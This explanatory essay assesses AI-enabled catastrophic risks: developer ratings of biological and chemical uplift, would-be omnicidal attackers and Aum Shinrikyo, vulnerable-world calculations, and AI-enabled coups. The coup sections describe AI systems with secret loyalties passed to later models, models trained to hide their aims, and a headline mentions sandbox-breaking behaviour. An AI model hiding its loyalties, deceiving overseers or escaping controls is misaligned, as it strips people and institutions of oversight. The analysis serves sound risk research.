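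The chance of an epidemic also depends on more than technical ability. The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, where threat includes both intent and capability. Neither survey asked about extinction, which would require an epidemic vastly larger than one that killed 100,000 people.

### How the developers rate their own models

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known kind of biological or chemical threat. A higher level, "Critical", includes models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the High level and was applying extra safeguards as a precaution.

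Anthropic similarly separates existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from new ones (CB-2). According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons of existing kinds and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

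In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 treated the underlying model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic's warning was clearer about groups that already have money and skill than about people with less training. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make chemical or biological weapons.

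Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, says the definition used to cover models that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The AI blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition leaves out other ways a model could help.

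The objection is a good one, because a model that doubled the output of ten weapons scientists would help them greatly even if it couldn't replace any of them. If the uplift that Anthropic described in June extended to new weapons, Mythos 5 would have been at least close to the old threshold. "Not CB-2" now rules out less than it did, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid crossing the old threshold.

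Later models have received the same rating. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. In the latest rating, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, released in November, had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card, thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it.

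Outsiders have only partly checked these biological ratings. The Center for AI Safety contributed to one of the CB-1 tests of Mythos 5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how well that model could do AI research, and the British government's AI Security Institute tested its hacking abilities and the safeguards against them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both organisations, along with a third, Frontier Design, also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, but it does not mention any outside tests of biology. Constantin reports that Anthropic did not ask for an outside audit of its August Risk Report. The decisions about CB-2 therefore depend largely on Anthropic's judgement of its own product.

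The ratings describe what a model could do without its filters. Most users can't get that much help, because Anthropic blocks most biology research in Fable, the version it sells widely, and passes those requests to a weaker model. But filters can fail, or a company can leave them off. Constantin reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without its biological weapons filters. This shows a gap in the safeguards, but it doesn't show that anyone used the gap to make a weapon.

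### Trained scientists and state programmes

Some of the best evidence about skilled users comes from the tests of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on two demanding research problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Sixteen people worked on each problem, and 13 of those on the virus problem and 14 of those on the rare-earth problem said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days. Their estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days.

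But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but misjudged which technical details mattered and how original its ideas were. In the earlier table's terms, it helped with knowledge and parts of planning. The participants' belief that they needed the model is also weaker evidence than a comparison with similar teams working without it.

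In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described the researchers as using the models to develop biological weapons, which goes further than Anthropic's own wording. Research that could support a weapon may have a peaceful purpose, so the cases are stronger evidence that skilled people want AI's help with such research than that anyone was building a weapon.

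A government needs AI for basic expertise less than a small group does, because it can hire scientists, build laboratories and spend years correcting mistakes. But AI could save it time and, as with a small group, reduce the number of specialists who might reveal the project. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran an illegal programme that employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom later defected and described it.

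In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin (2024) adds that faster development might make leaders more confident that they could break a treaty without being caught. He also thinks governments have little interest in biological weapons, because a disease is hard to use for a limited military purpose. So AI probably helps groups with some scientific training but too few specialists the most, proportionally, though a state would still be more likely to complete the later stages.

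### Why nuclear, chemical and cyber weapons are different

Even a brilliant AI adviser would do little to help a small group build a nuclear weapon. The basic science has been public for decades, but a bomb also needs fissile material, which takes a large industrial effort to produce and which governments and inspectors watch closely.

Martin suggests that AI-assisted research might one day lead to nuclear weapons that need no fissile material. Factories could then make them much like other weapons, and controlling fissile material, the main way of preventing their spread, would no longer work. Nobody is known to have built such a weapon, and he expects nuclear weapons to improve slowly because developing them depends on complicated hardware.

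Chemical weapons are easier to make than nuclear ones, but they don't reproduce, so harming ten times as many people generally takes about ten times as much material and a way to spread it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, a lot of money and its own production facility, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. AI might help a similar group kill many more, but chemical weapons alone seem unlikely to threaten civilisation without production and delivery on the scale of a major war.

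A contagious disease multiplies and spreads from person to person, which leaves an attacker less to produce and deliver. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Real outbreaks do not keep growing at this rate, because people change their behaviour and doctors intervene. Still, a small amount of material could do enormous damage, so knowledge and skill matter more relative to industrial capacity. This is why developers and researchers worry most about biology, though it is doubtful that any pathogen could reach everyone.

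Cyberattacks need even less equipment, and AI is already very good at finding flaws in software. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws. But cyberattacks kill people only indirectly, for example by cutting off electricity or disrupting hospitals. They could cause many deaths, especially if they lasted for months, but people can repair systems, operate some by hand and help each other, and attackers can't directly reach people who live without computers.

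Defenders can use the same AI. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser, and a Mozilla engineer said that the remaining flaws were fewer and subtler after each round. Martin thinks attackers have the advantage for now, but that automated defence might eventually give it to defenders. He doubts that cyberattacks could do more damage than nuclear war unless the world became very heavily automated or an attacker gained control of automated military command systems.

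That exception is one reason not to ignore cyberattacks. Another is that they could help someone steal an AI model and remove its safeguards. In his post on the August Risk Report, thezvi thought it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main threat models, though he accepted that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own. OpenAI's scheme has High and Critical levels for both cyber and biological capabilities.

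### Could automated research produce something worse?

So far the question has mostly been how AI helps people make known kinds of weapons. If AI could do most scientific research, it might also produce new kinds. Martin considered eight military technologies that AI might improve and asked nine questions about each, such as how soon AI could do the intellectual work, whether factories could automate production and whether the result could be more destructive than nuclear war.

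| Technology | When Martin expects it to matter | Worse than nuclear war? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Within about 5 years | Yes, potentially |
| Cyberattacks | Within about 5 years | No, with the exceptions above |
| Autonomous drones | More than 5 years away | Possible but unlikely |
| Automated strategic command | More than 5 years away | Probably not |
| Faster weapons research | More than 5 years away | Probably not by itself |
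| Improved nuclear weapons | 10–30 years away | Plausibly, if total explosive power grew |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10–30 years away | Plausibly far worse |
| Weapons in orbit and other "wild cards" | 10–30 years away | Plausibly far worse |

His judgements about the last three are the most speculative. Nanotechnology weapons would be tiny machines, perhaps able to copy themselves, and would require new scientific ideas and extremely precise manufacturing. Weapons in orbit would need a large space industry and would break an existing treaty if they were weapons of mass destruction. Martin says he could not examine any of his 72 combinations of technology and question deeply, so the table is more useful as a guide to what to investigate than as a forecast.

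Two of the entries, automated command and faster research, are not weapons, but faster research could still be dangerous because it would give rivals less time to respond. Martin imagines a new type of drone swarm going from concept to mass production in one year instead of the usual 15, which could frighten other countries even if the drones were no deadlier than existing weapons.

The main objection to the idea that AI will bring rapid progress on new weapons is that research also requires experiments, construction and testing. If these take up 70% of a project's time and AI reduces the rest to nothing, the project goes only $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$ times as fast. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 finished a calculation about black holes, largely on its own, that physicists had abandoned as too laborious, but that calculation needed no laboratory. Even in AI research, which happens mostly on computers,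 the speedup may be modest. According to thezvi, METR recently estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work by a factor of about 1.9, or possibly up to 3.

This objection would be weaker if AI could predict the results of experiments accurately enough to skip most of them, or if robots could carry them out. Martin says faster progress in robotics is one of the developments that would change his priorities. Drones and possibly better nuclear weapons would arrive sooner, so biological weapons would stand out less from other weapons.

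Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research, in any field, was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) reviewed only that section, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The risk may still have been very low, but Anthropic has since released considerably more capable models.

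## Would anyone use such weapons to kill everyone?

Hardly anyone who fights for a cause wants to kill everybody. A group fighting for a homeland, for example, needs people to live in it. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, said that most terrorists "have constituencies and things they want to achieve" (George Mason University, *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists*, 2023).

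Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to publish as Phil Torres, argued that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but neglected the people who might use them. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres imagined a world where everyone had access to a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else's too. That rules out nearly all governments and political terrorists. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they expect to survive them. Torres found religious movements that had chosen mass suicide and others that wanted outsiders to die, but no notable group that wanted both.

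### Who might want it

Torres and a later article, *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), describe several kinds of people who might come close:

- **Apocalyptic believers** think that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Most of them expect a chosen few to survive.
- **Radical environmentalists** may see humanity as a disease of the planet. In the 1970s a Chicago group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Others, such as the "Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski, wanted to end industrial civilisation without ending the species.
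- **People who want to end suffering** may conclude that the surest way is to end all life. The philosopher R. N. Smart described such a "benevolent world-exploder" in 1958, as an objection to the view that only reducing suffering matters.
- **People with a private grievance** may extend their hatred from a school or a town to everyone. Torres suspects that this is the most numerous kind.

In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual who had explicitly adopted the goal of ending suffering by ending life. Two years later, a 25-year-old man blew himself up with a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people. He believed in efilism ("life" spelled backwards), which holds that exterminating all conscious beings would be good. According to Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025), nobody had previously linked efilism to violent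 extremism. The bomber had asked an AI chat application about explosives, according to the federal complaint described in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), though this doesn't show that the answers made any difference. His case shows that someone can want all life to end and be willing to kill for it, although he attacked only one building.

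Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. They are somewhat reassured that a lone attacker would have much more difficulty than a group, and that a group's members would usually all have to share the aim. If one person in 10,000 had that aim (an invented figure), the chance that three people chosen at random all had it would be one in a trillion. But people don't choose their friends at random, and the internet helps those with very rare beliefs find each other.

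They may not need a worked-out doctrine either. ISD's *Hybrid Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* defines nihilistic violence as violence that comes from a misanthropic worldview and has no ideological motive. ISD, which researches extremism, links online subcultures of this kind to several mass attacks in 2024 and 2025. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point explains that researchers disagree about how far members of these subcultures follow an ideology. Either way, hating people in general is very different from planning to kill everyone.

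Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later sorted dangerous people by their goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. The first three goals don't require killing everyone, and the best-documented group with such ambitions wanted to start an apocalyptic war.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it, as Bleek describes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

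By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and even more in Russia, according to a US Senate staff statement that year. ICT's *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo* reports estimates of the cult's assets ranging from $300 million to $1 billion. Much of the money came from members' savings, and the rest from businesses, fraud and extortion. The cult recruited trained scientists and sought more in Russia, where many Soviet weapons experts were out of work.

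Even with all this, Aum's biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. In one case the cult went ahead with an attack even though the mice in its own tests had stayed healthy. One member reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. The cult turned to chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

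Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), drew ten lessons, which Wittes (2011) reproduces in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. One is that the leaders kept the work secret more easily by doing most of the important parts themselves, but this cut them off from people with the skills they lacked. The hierarchy also gave power over the programmes to people with poor judgement.

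AI could ease this trade-off by replacing some of the specialists. It is less clear that AI could have prevented bad decisions, because people who released a weapon after their own test had failed might have ignored its advice too.

The police pursued Aum feebly but still disrupted its weapons programme. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. Later, neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building, and officers collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. Danzig's team concluded that police pressure can hold back a weapons programme even when it doesn't deter the people running it.

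Bleek argues that much of the cult's failure came from its own bungling, so a more careful group might do better. Danzig's team also noted that failures came before or alongside the cult's successes, so a failed attack may be a warning that the same people will try again. On the other hand, the subway attack and another event of the period led several prominent Americans to predict a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), but no such attack occurred in that time.

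Aum is only one case, and it was a very odd group whose members also looked into earthquake machines. We can learn little from it about how often such groups arise. Aum also did not try to kill everyone, since its members expected to survive.

### When rare motives are enough

Bostrom (2019) argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that civilisation could be in danger even if such people remain extremely rare. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has not yet drawn a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

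In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no dependable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

One of his examples is "easy nukes", in which nuclear bombs turn out to be easy to make from common materials. Removing half of the people who wanted to use them would do little good. If there would otherwise be an average of ten attacks a year, there would still be five, and the chance of a year without any would be under 1%.

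Bostrom counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, a threshold far below extinction. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, he and Matthew van der Merwe call the hypothesis an open question, though they think it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The astronomer Martin Rees makes a similar point with an image of millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the number of fingers. Suppose a million people could carry out a devastating attack, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so successfully in a given year. The yearly risk is about

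$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000} = 1\%$$

and over 50 years it is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

If only a thousand people could do it, the same individual chance would give a yearly risk of about 0.001%, or 0.05% over 50 years. The larger group's members are no more hateful, so its risk is higher only because it has more people.

### Testing the calculation

The calculation treats each person's chance as independent of everyone else's, but all of them face the same laws of nature. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no small group can make such a weapon, and that otherwise each of the million people has a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding each year. The average chance per person is still 1 in 100 million, and the risk in the first year is still about 1%. But the risk over 50 years can't exceed 10%, because in nine cases out of ten nobody ever succeeds. One attack might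 also make others more likely, because some attackers imitate earlier ones. The Palm Springs bomber copied earlier killers and tried to livestream his attack, as some of them had.

Defences won't stay constant either. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the 50-year total would be about 18%. If it doubled every ten years, because more people gained the means or defenders fell behind, the total would be about 96%. The trend therefore matters more than the starting figure, but there is little evidence about it. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computers. This is a good objection to claims that the danger is already growing, but a weaker one to a warning about a technology that doesn't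 exist yet, because past data couldn't show its effects.

The calculation also assumes that the people who gain the means are like those who already have them. Those who have them today would mostly be trained scientists, with careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something. If AI enabled a million less skilled people to try, each might be ten times as likely to make an attempt, but each attempt might be only a tenth as likely to succeed. The average chance of a successful attack per person would then stay the same. No one knows whether these differences would cancel out. Some skilled people do have bad intentions. The head of Aum's biological programme, for example, had done doctoral studies in virology. Beginners have so far gained little from AI in the laboratory, so the number of capable people is probably still far below a million.

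Even if the million existed, they would create a risk of a devastating attack. To cause extinction, an attack would also have to reach the last isolated communities, which the RAND team saw as the main obstacle to killing everyone with a disease. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists could in theory cause existential harm but are extremely unlikely to do so in the near to medium term. The many-actors argument is a much better reason to worry about attacks that kill millions than about extinction.

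### Catastrophes that nobody wants

Torres points out that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would cause one deliberately. The many-actors calculation also applies to accidents. If millions of hobbyists one day handled dangerous organisms at home, even a tiny accident rate could be too high. Professionals make mistakes too. Torres mentions an American government laboratory that contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu.

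States have the resources to make worse weapons than any cult, and they may keep them for deterrence. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces might secretly develop a contagious weapon to use in retaliation, hoping never to release it. But the weapon could leak. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The damage was limited because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but an engineered contagious disease might spread further. Such a disease would also threaten the country that made it, so most governments have good reason to avoid these weapons.

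A government can also miscalculate how much force it can safely use. Torres gives the example of a state that wants to use nuclear missiles to win a war and has to guess how many it can fire without causing a nuclear winter.

Terrorists might also start a war between states. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how a group could make a nuclear power believe that its rival had attacked it, either by interfering with warning systems or by staging an attack and planting false evidence. Better AI-generated forgeries could help with the deception. The group wouldn't need a weapon capable of killing everyone, but the two governments would have to be close to war already, and their leaders would have to react as the group hoped.

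Even an ordinary attack could lead a frightened government to take dangerous risks. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe, for example, a state that hurriedly removes the safeguards from a superintelligent AI to hunt down terrorists. Martin is more concerned that cheap, powerful weapons could spread slowly and leave the world permanently vulnerable. He includes this under "decay", a gradual weakening of society. He thinks decay is quite likely but would usually stop short of an existential catastrophe, with the spread of weapons as the main exception.

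### Does AI favour attack or defence?

AI could help defenders at nearly every stage. Police could use it to connect suspicious purchases, and companies that make DNA to order could use it to recognise dangerous sequences. Hospitals and sewage-monitoring programmes could use it to notice an unfamiliar disease sooner. AI companies can also look for dangerous requests from their users, though not from people who run a model on their own computers.

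Kallenborn and Ackerman recall the Irish Republican Army's warning that its targets had to be lucky all the time while the IRA had to be lucky only once. That holds across many attackers, but a single weapons project partly reverses the advantage, because the attackers have to get every stage right and the police may need to notice only one.

Defence against a disease doesn't have to be perfect either. If each infected person infects two others, measures that prevent 60% of infections reduce the average to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. A hundred cases would then lead to about 400 more before the outbreak died out. Without the measures, they would lead to about 100,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection alone. An attacker could start outbreaks in many places, but each would shrink as long as people kept the measures up.

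Defenders' main difficulty is time. AI may design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people. An attacker also has to do slow physical work, but can do it in secret and choose when to finish. Defenders can do some of their work beforehand by stockpiling good masks and installing air filters, which work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet.

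## How could a small group use obedient AI to seize a state?

Rulers, even dictators, depend on the support of many people. Soldiers and police have to carry out orders, officials have to collect taxes and keep records, and workers have to keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In 1973, Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line obeyed, but the episode helped turn the country against Nixon, who left office ten months later.

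In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes state power illegitimately, using AI in place of the human support that a coup would otherwise need. If AI could do these supporters' jobs, a ruler could manage without their consent. No such coup is known to have happened, so concern about them is based on how ordinary coups work and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

### How ordinary coups succeed

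For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He found that coups tend to succeed when the plotters can make their victory look inevitable. In his account, officers care less about who governs than about being on the winning side without having to fight their own army. A coup is therefore a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others will do.

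Take an officer who much prefers the existing government. Suppose that backing the winner is worth 10 to him if the government survives and 4 if the plotters win, and that backing the loser is worth nothing. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability $q$, he does better by going along with it when

$$4q > 10(1-q)$$

or when $q$ is above about 0.71. A coup could succeed against an army made up entirely of such officers, as long as each of them believed that the others had already given in.

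Plotters often capture radio stations first to convince others that the coup already has support. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describes another tactic in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, the silence looks to each commander like proof that the others agree.

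Controlling the news is not always enough for a coup to succeed. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster, a private news channel and a newspaper in 2016 and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters also controlled the messages until mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Rabinowitz thinks loyalty mattered more than messages in that case. She also suspects that plotters' messages can be convincing only if people already doubt the government's right to rule.

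AI could help plotters whichever account is right. It could flood an army with false reports that the coup had won, or replace the loyal officers who might have arrested the plotters. But a machine has no career or family to protect, so it needn't join the side others are joining, as Singh's officers do. A machine built to resist unlawful orders might go on resisting after every human officer had given up. Whether AI makes coups easier therefore depends heavily on whose orders it follows.

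### Loyal machines, secret loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three developments that would make coups more likely, even in established democracies. All three assume AI much more capable than any that existed when the report appeared in April 2025. Such AI would outperform top human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and would control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers.

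One danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader, which could come about without a plot. For example, a country facing a dangerous rival might buy robot soldiers in a hurry, and its head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, might insist that they obey his orders. The developers might then train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first if the two conflict. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that under current American law it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to obey the president. The civil service could also become loyal to one leader if a popular president replaced officials with AI systems that checked very little besides his instructions. Davidson and his co-authors think the most plausible leaders would at first want much less than total power, such as a government that does what it is told.

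The loyalty could also be secret. Unlike a single human spy, a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce with the same hidden loyalty. If those systems helped develop later ones, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached the models that armies buy. Davidson and colleagues consider the executives of leading AI companies the most likely to benefit, though officials or foreign governments could also try it. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. In 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover, but nobody knows whether detection will improve as fast as the deception does. Plotters could also be deceived if their AI was only pretending to be loyal to them.

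The last of the three dangers is that a few people will have the most powerful AI to themselves. Only a handful of organisations develop it, and their leaders could restrict the best systems to a small circle on security grounds. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to run about $10^{23}$ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between

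$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 10^{6} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10^{10}$$

copies at once, or between a million and ten billion. The width of the range shows how rough the estimate is, but even the low end would give one person more expert staff than most governments employ, none of whom would leak.

Even with a million AI strategists advising them, plotters trying to take control of a country would still need some way to use force or to prevent others from using it.

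### Armies, presidents and companies

A leader could use a heavily automated army to seize a state if its machines were loyal to him, whether openly or secretly. Otherwise he could try to hack them. Davidson and colleagues note that one company's AI might have helped to design most of the machines, so they could share the same flaws, which would make it easier to hack enough of them at once. AI is already good at finding such flaws, so when this method becomes feasible probably depends mostly on when armies deploy large autonomous forces.

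An army with human soldiers could also be vulnerable if its officers all relied on the same AI adviser. In one of the report's scenarios, a group of officers hacks the adviser and uses it to tell everyone simultaneously that the coup has broad support and is already over. Capturing a radio station would serve a similar purpose, but the AI adviser can speak to each officer individually and has a record of giving good advice.

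Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. A more familiar danger there is that elected leaders dismantle the checks on their own power, which political scientists call backsliding. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela tried both. Because his 1992 coup attempt had widespread support, Singh blames its failure on a garbled message. Chávez was later elected president, and under him and his successor, Venezuela became authoritarian after decades of democracy.

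Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them in full against selected opponents. AI could also replace officials in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. And a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep ordinary taxpayers content, a problem that some oil-rich countries already have.

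A company might even build its own force. Davidson and colleagues imagine one that automates its research and then its factories, replaces all its employees and earns trillions of dollars. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make a swarm of tiny drones, which attack key officials and then patrol the capital. Lawsuits against monopolies can take years, so the law might act too slowly. But a government could also arrest the chief executive or cut off the factories' electricity. It would almost certainly notice such a large company with no employees, so the plan would work only if the government misjudged the company's intentions for a long time. Davidson and colleagues consider it less plausible that a company would set out to build a secret army from the start.

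### One scenario, step by step

The report's scenario of a coup by an elected leader does not require robot soldiers. The left-hand column follows that scenario, and the right-hand column lists people and systems that could interrupt it.

| What the leader does | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security | Legislators withhold money or authority, or insist on independent oversight |
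| Keeps the most capable systems for himself | Staff and auditors demand that the legislature and other parties get the same access, and review how he uses his |
| Wins landslides with AI-designed messages and influence campaigns | Opponents use comparable AI, and journalists expose the campaigns |
| Watches the population and prosecutes opponents selectively | Judges dismiss the cases, officials refuse or leak, and AI trained to reject partisan work declines |
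| Secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers | AI trained to obey the law refuses, investigators trace the attack, and legislators ask for evidence |
| Dissolves the legislature and appoints a new body | Soldiers and police refuse to enforce the decision, and workers strike |

If each of these six steps had a 30% chance of failing, and the chances were independent, the leader would succeed only about 12% of the time:

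$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12$$

The steps would not be independent, because once the leader alone had the best AI, his opponents would be weaker at every later step. The first few steps would be the easiest to stop, but they might be legal, and a government could have honest reasons for centralising a dangerous technology. A later secret attack would be plainly criminal, but by then fewer people could prevent it.

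The scenario is least convincing at the end. The soldiers and police are apparently still human, and the leader gets his way because he has so much influence over public opinion and few checks remain. AI would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to achieve this in a country where people were used to voting governments out. Without that influence, he would need machines to enforce his orders.

### How much would have to be automated first?

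A leader could seize power with much less automation than he would need to keep it. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and Davidson and colleagues list the 1981 coup in Ghana as the work of only ten. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that 10% of an automated army might be enough if it were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

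That proviso creates an awkward choice for whoever designs the 90%. Armed robots that stand aside when the law is unclear would be doing what a plotter wants, even though standing aside seems cautious. Robots that use force against people they judge to be plotters could themselves start a coup if that judgement were mistaken or manipulated.

Running a country after seizing it would take far more labour than the seizure itself. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with it. A regime with AI could replace striking officials fairly early, because much of their work happens on computers. Replacing farmers, nurses and electricians would require many capable robots. Until those existed, workers could still make a country ungovernable, though they would first have to overcome the fear of striking alone.

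A coup early in automation would therefore be dangerous but perhaps reversible. If the new ruler stayed in power long enough to automate the remaining work, he could do without even the allies who had helped him. Whether he could then rule indefinitely or extend his power over other countries is a separate question.

### Would rival AI companies prevent it?

If one company or government had far better AI than anyone else, its leaders might use it however they liked. With several companies at about the same level, legislators and opposition parties could get good advice elsewhere, and outsiders would be better able to examine a suspicious model. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but they think it would remain serious with several, because a company's executives or senior officials could still exploit their positions.

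Rival AI companies may not stay level, for two main reasons. The cost of developing the best AI is rising quickly, which may drive some companies out. And once AI can do most AI research, the company whose AI is best at it could pull further ahead. A rival company also has no army, so it could expose a coup or help the people resisting it, but could not defeat it.

Buying military AI from several suppliers is one of the report's main recommendations, and its value depends on the same awkward choice about standing aside. Suppose an army buys a quarter of its machines from each of four suppliers, and that each supplier's machines independently have a 5% chance of carrying a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one supplier's machines do is

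$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$$

compared with 5% if the army had bought everything from one supplier. If a quarter of the machines could win while the rest stood idle, using four suppliers would have made a coup more likely. If the rest would resist, so that a plotter needed three of the four, the chance would fall to about 1 in 2,000, and lower still because all three would have to be loyal to the same person. The independence would disappear, however, if the four suppliers had used the same company's AI to design their products.

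### Would an AI that obeys the law refuse?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. An agent would refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. The proposal extends an old principle that people acting on somebody else's behalf have their own duty to obey the law and remain accountable for breaking it (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

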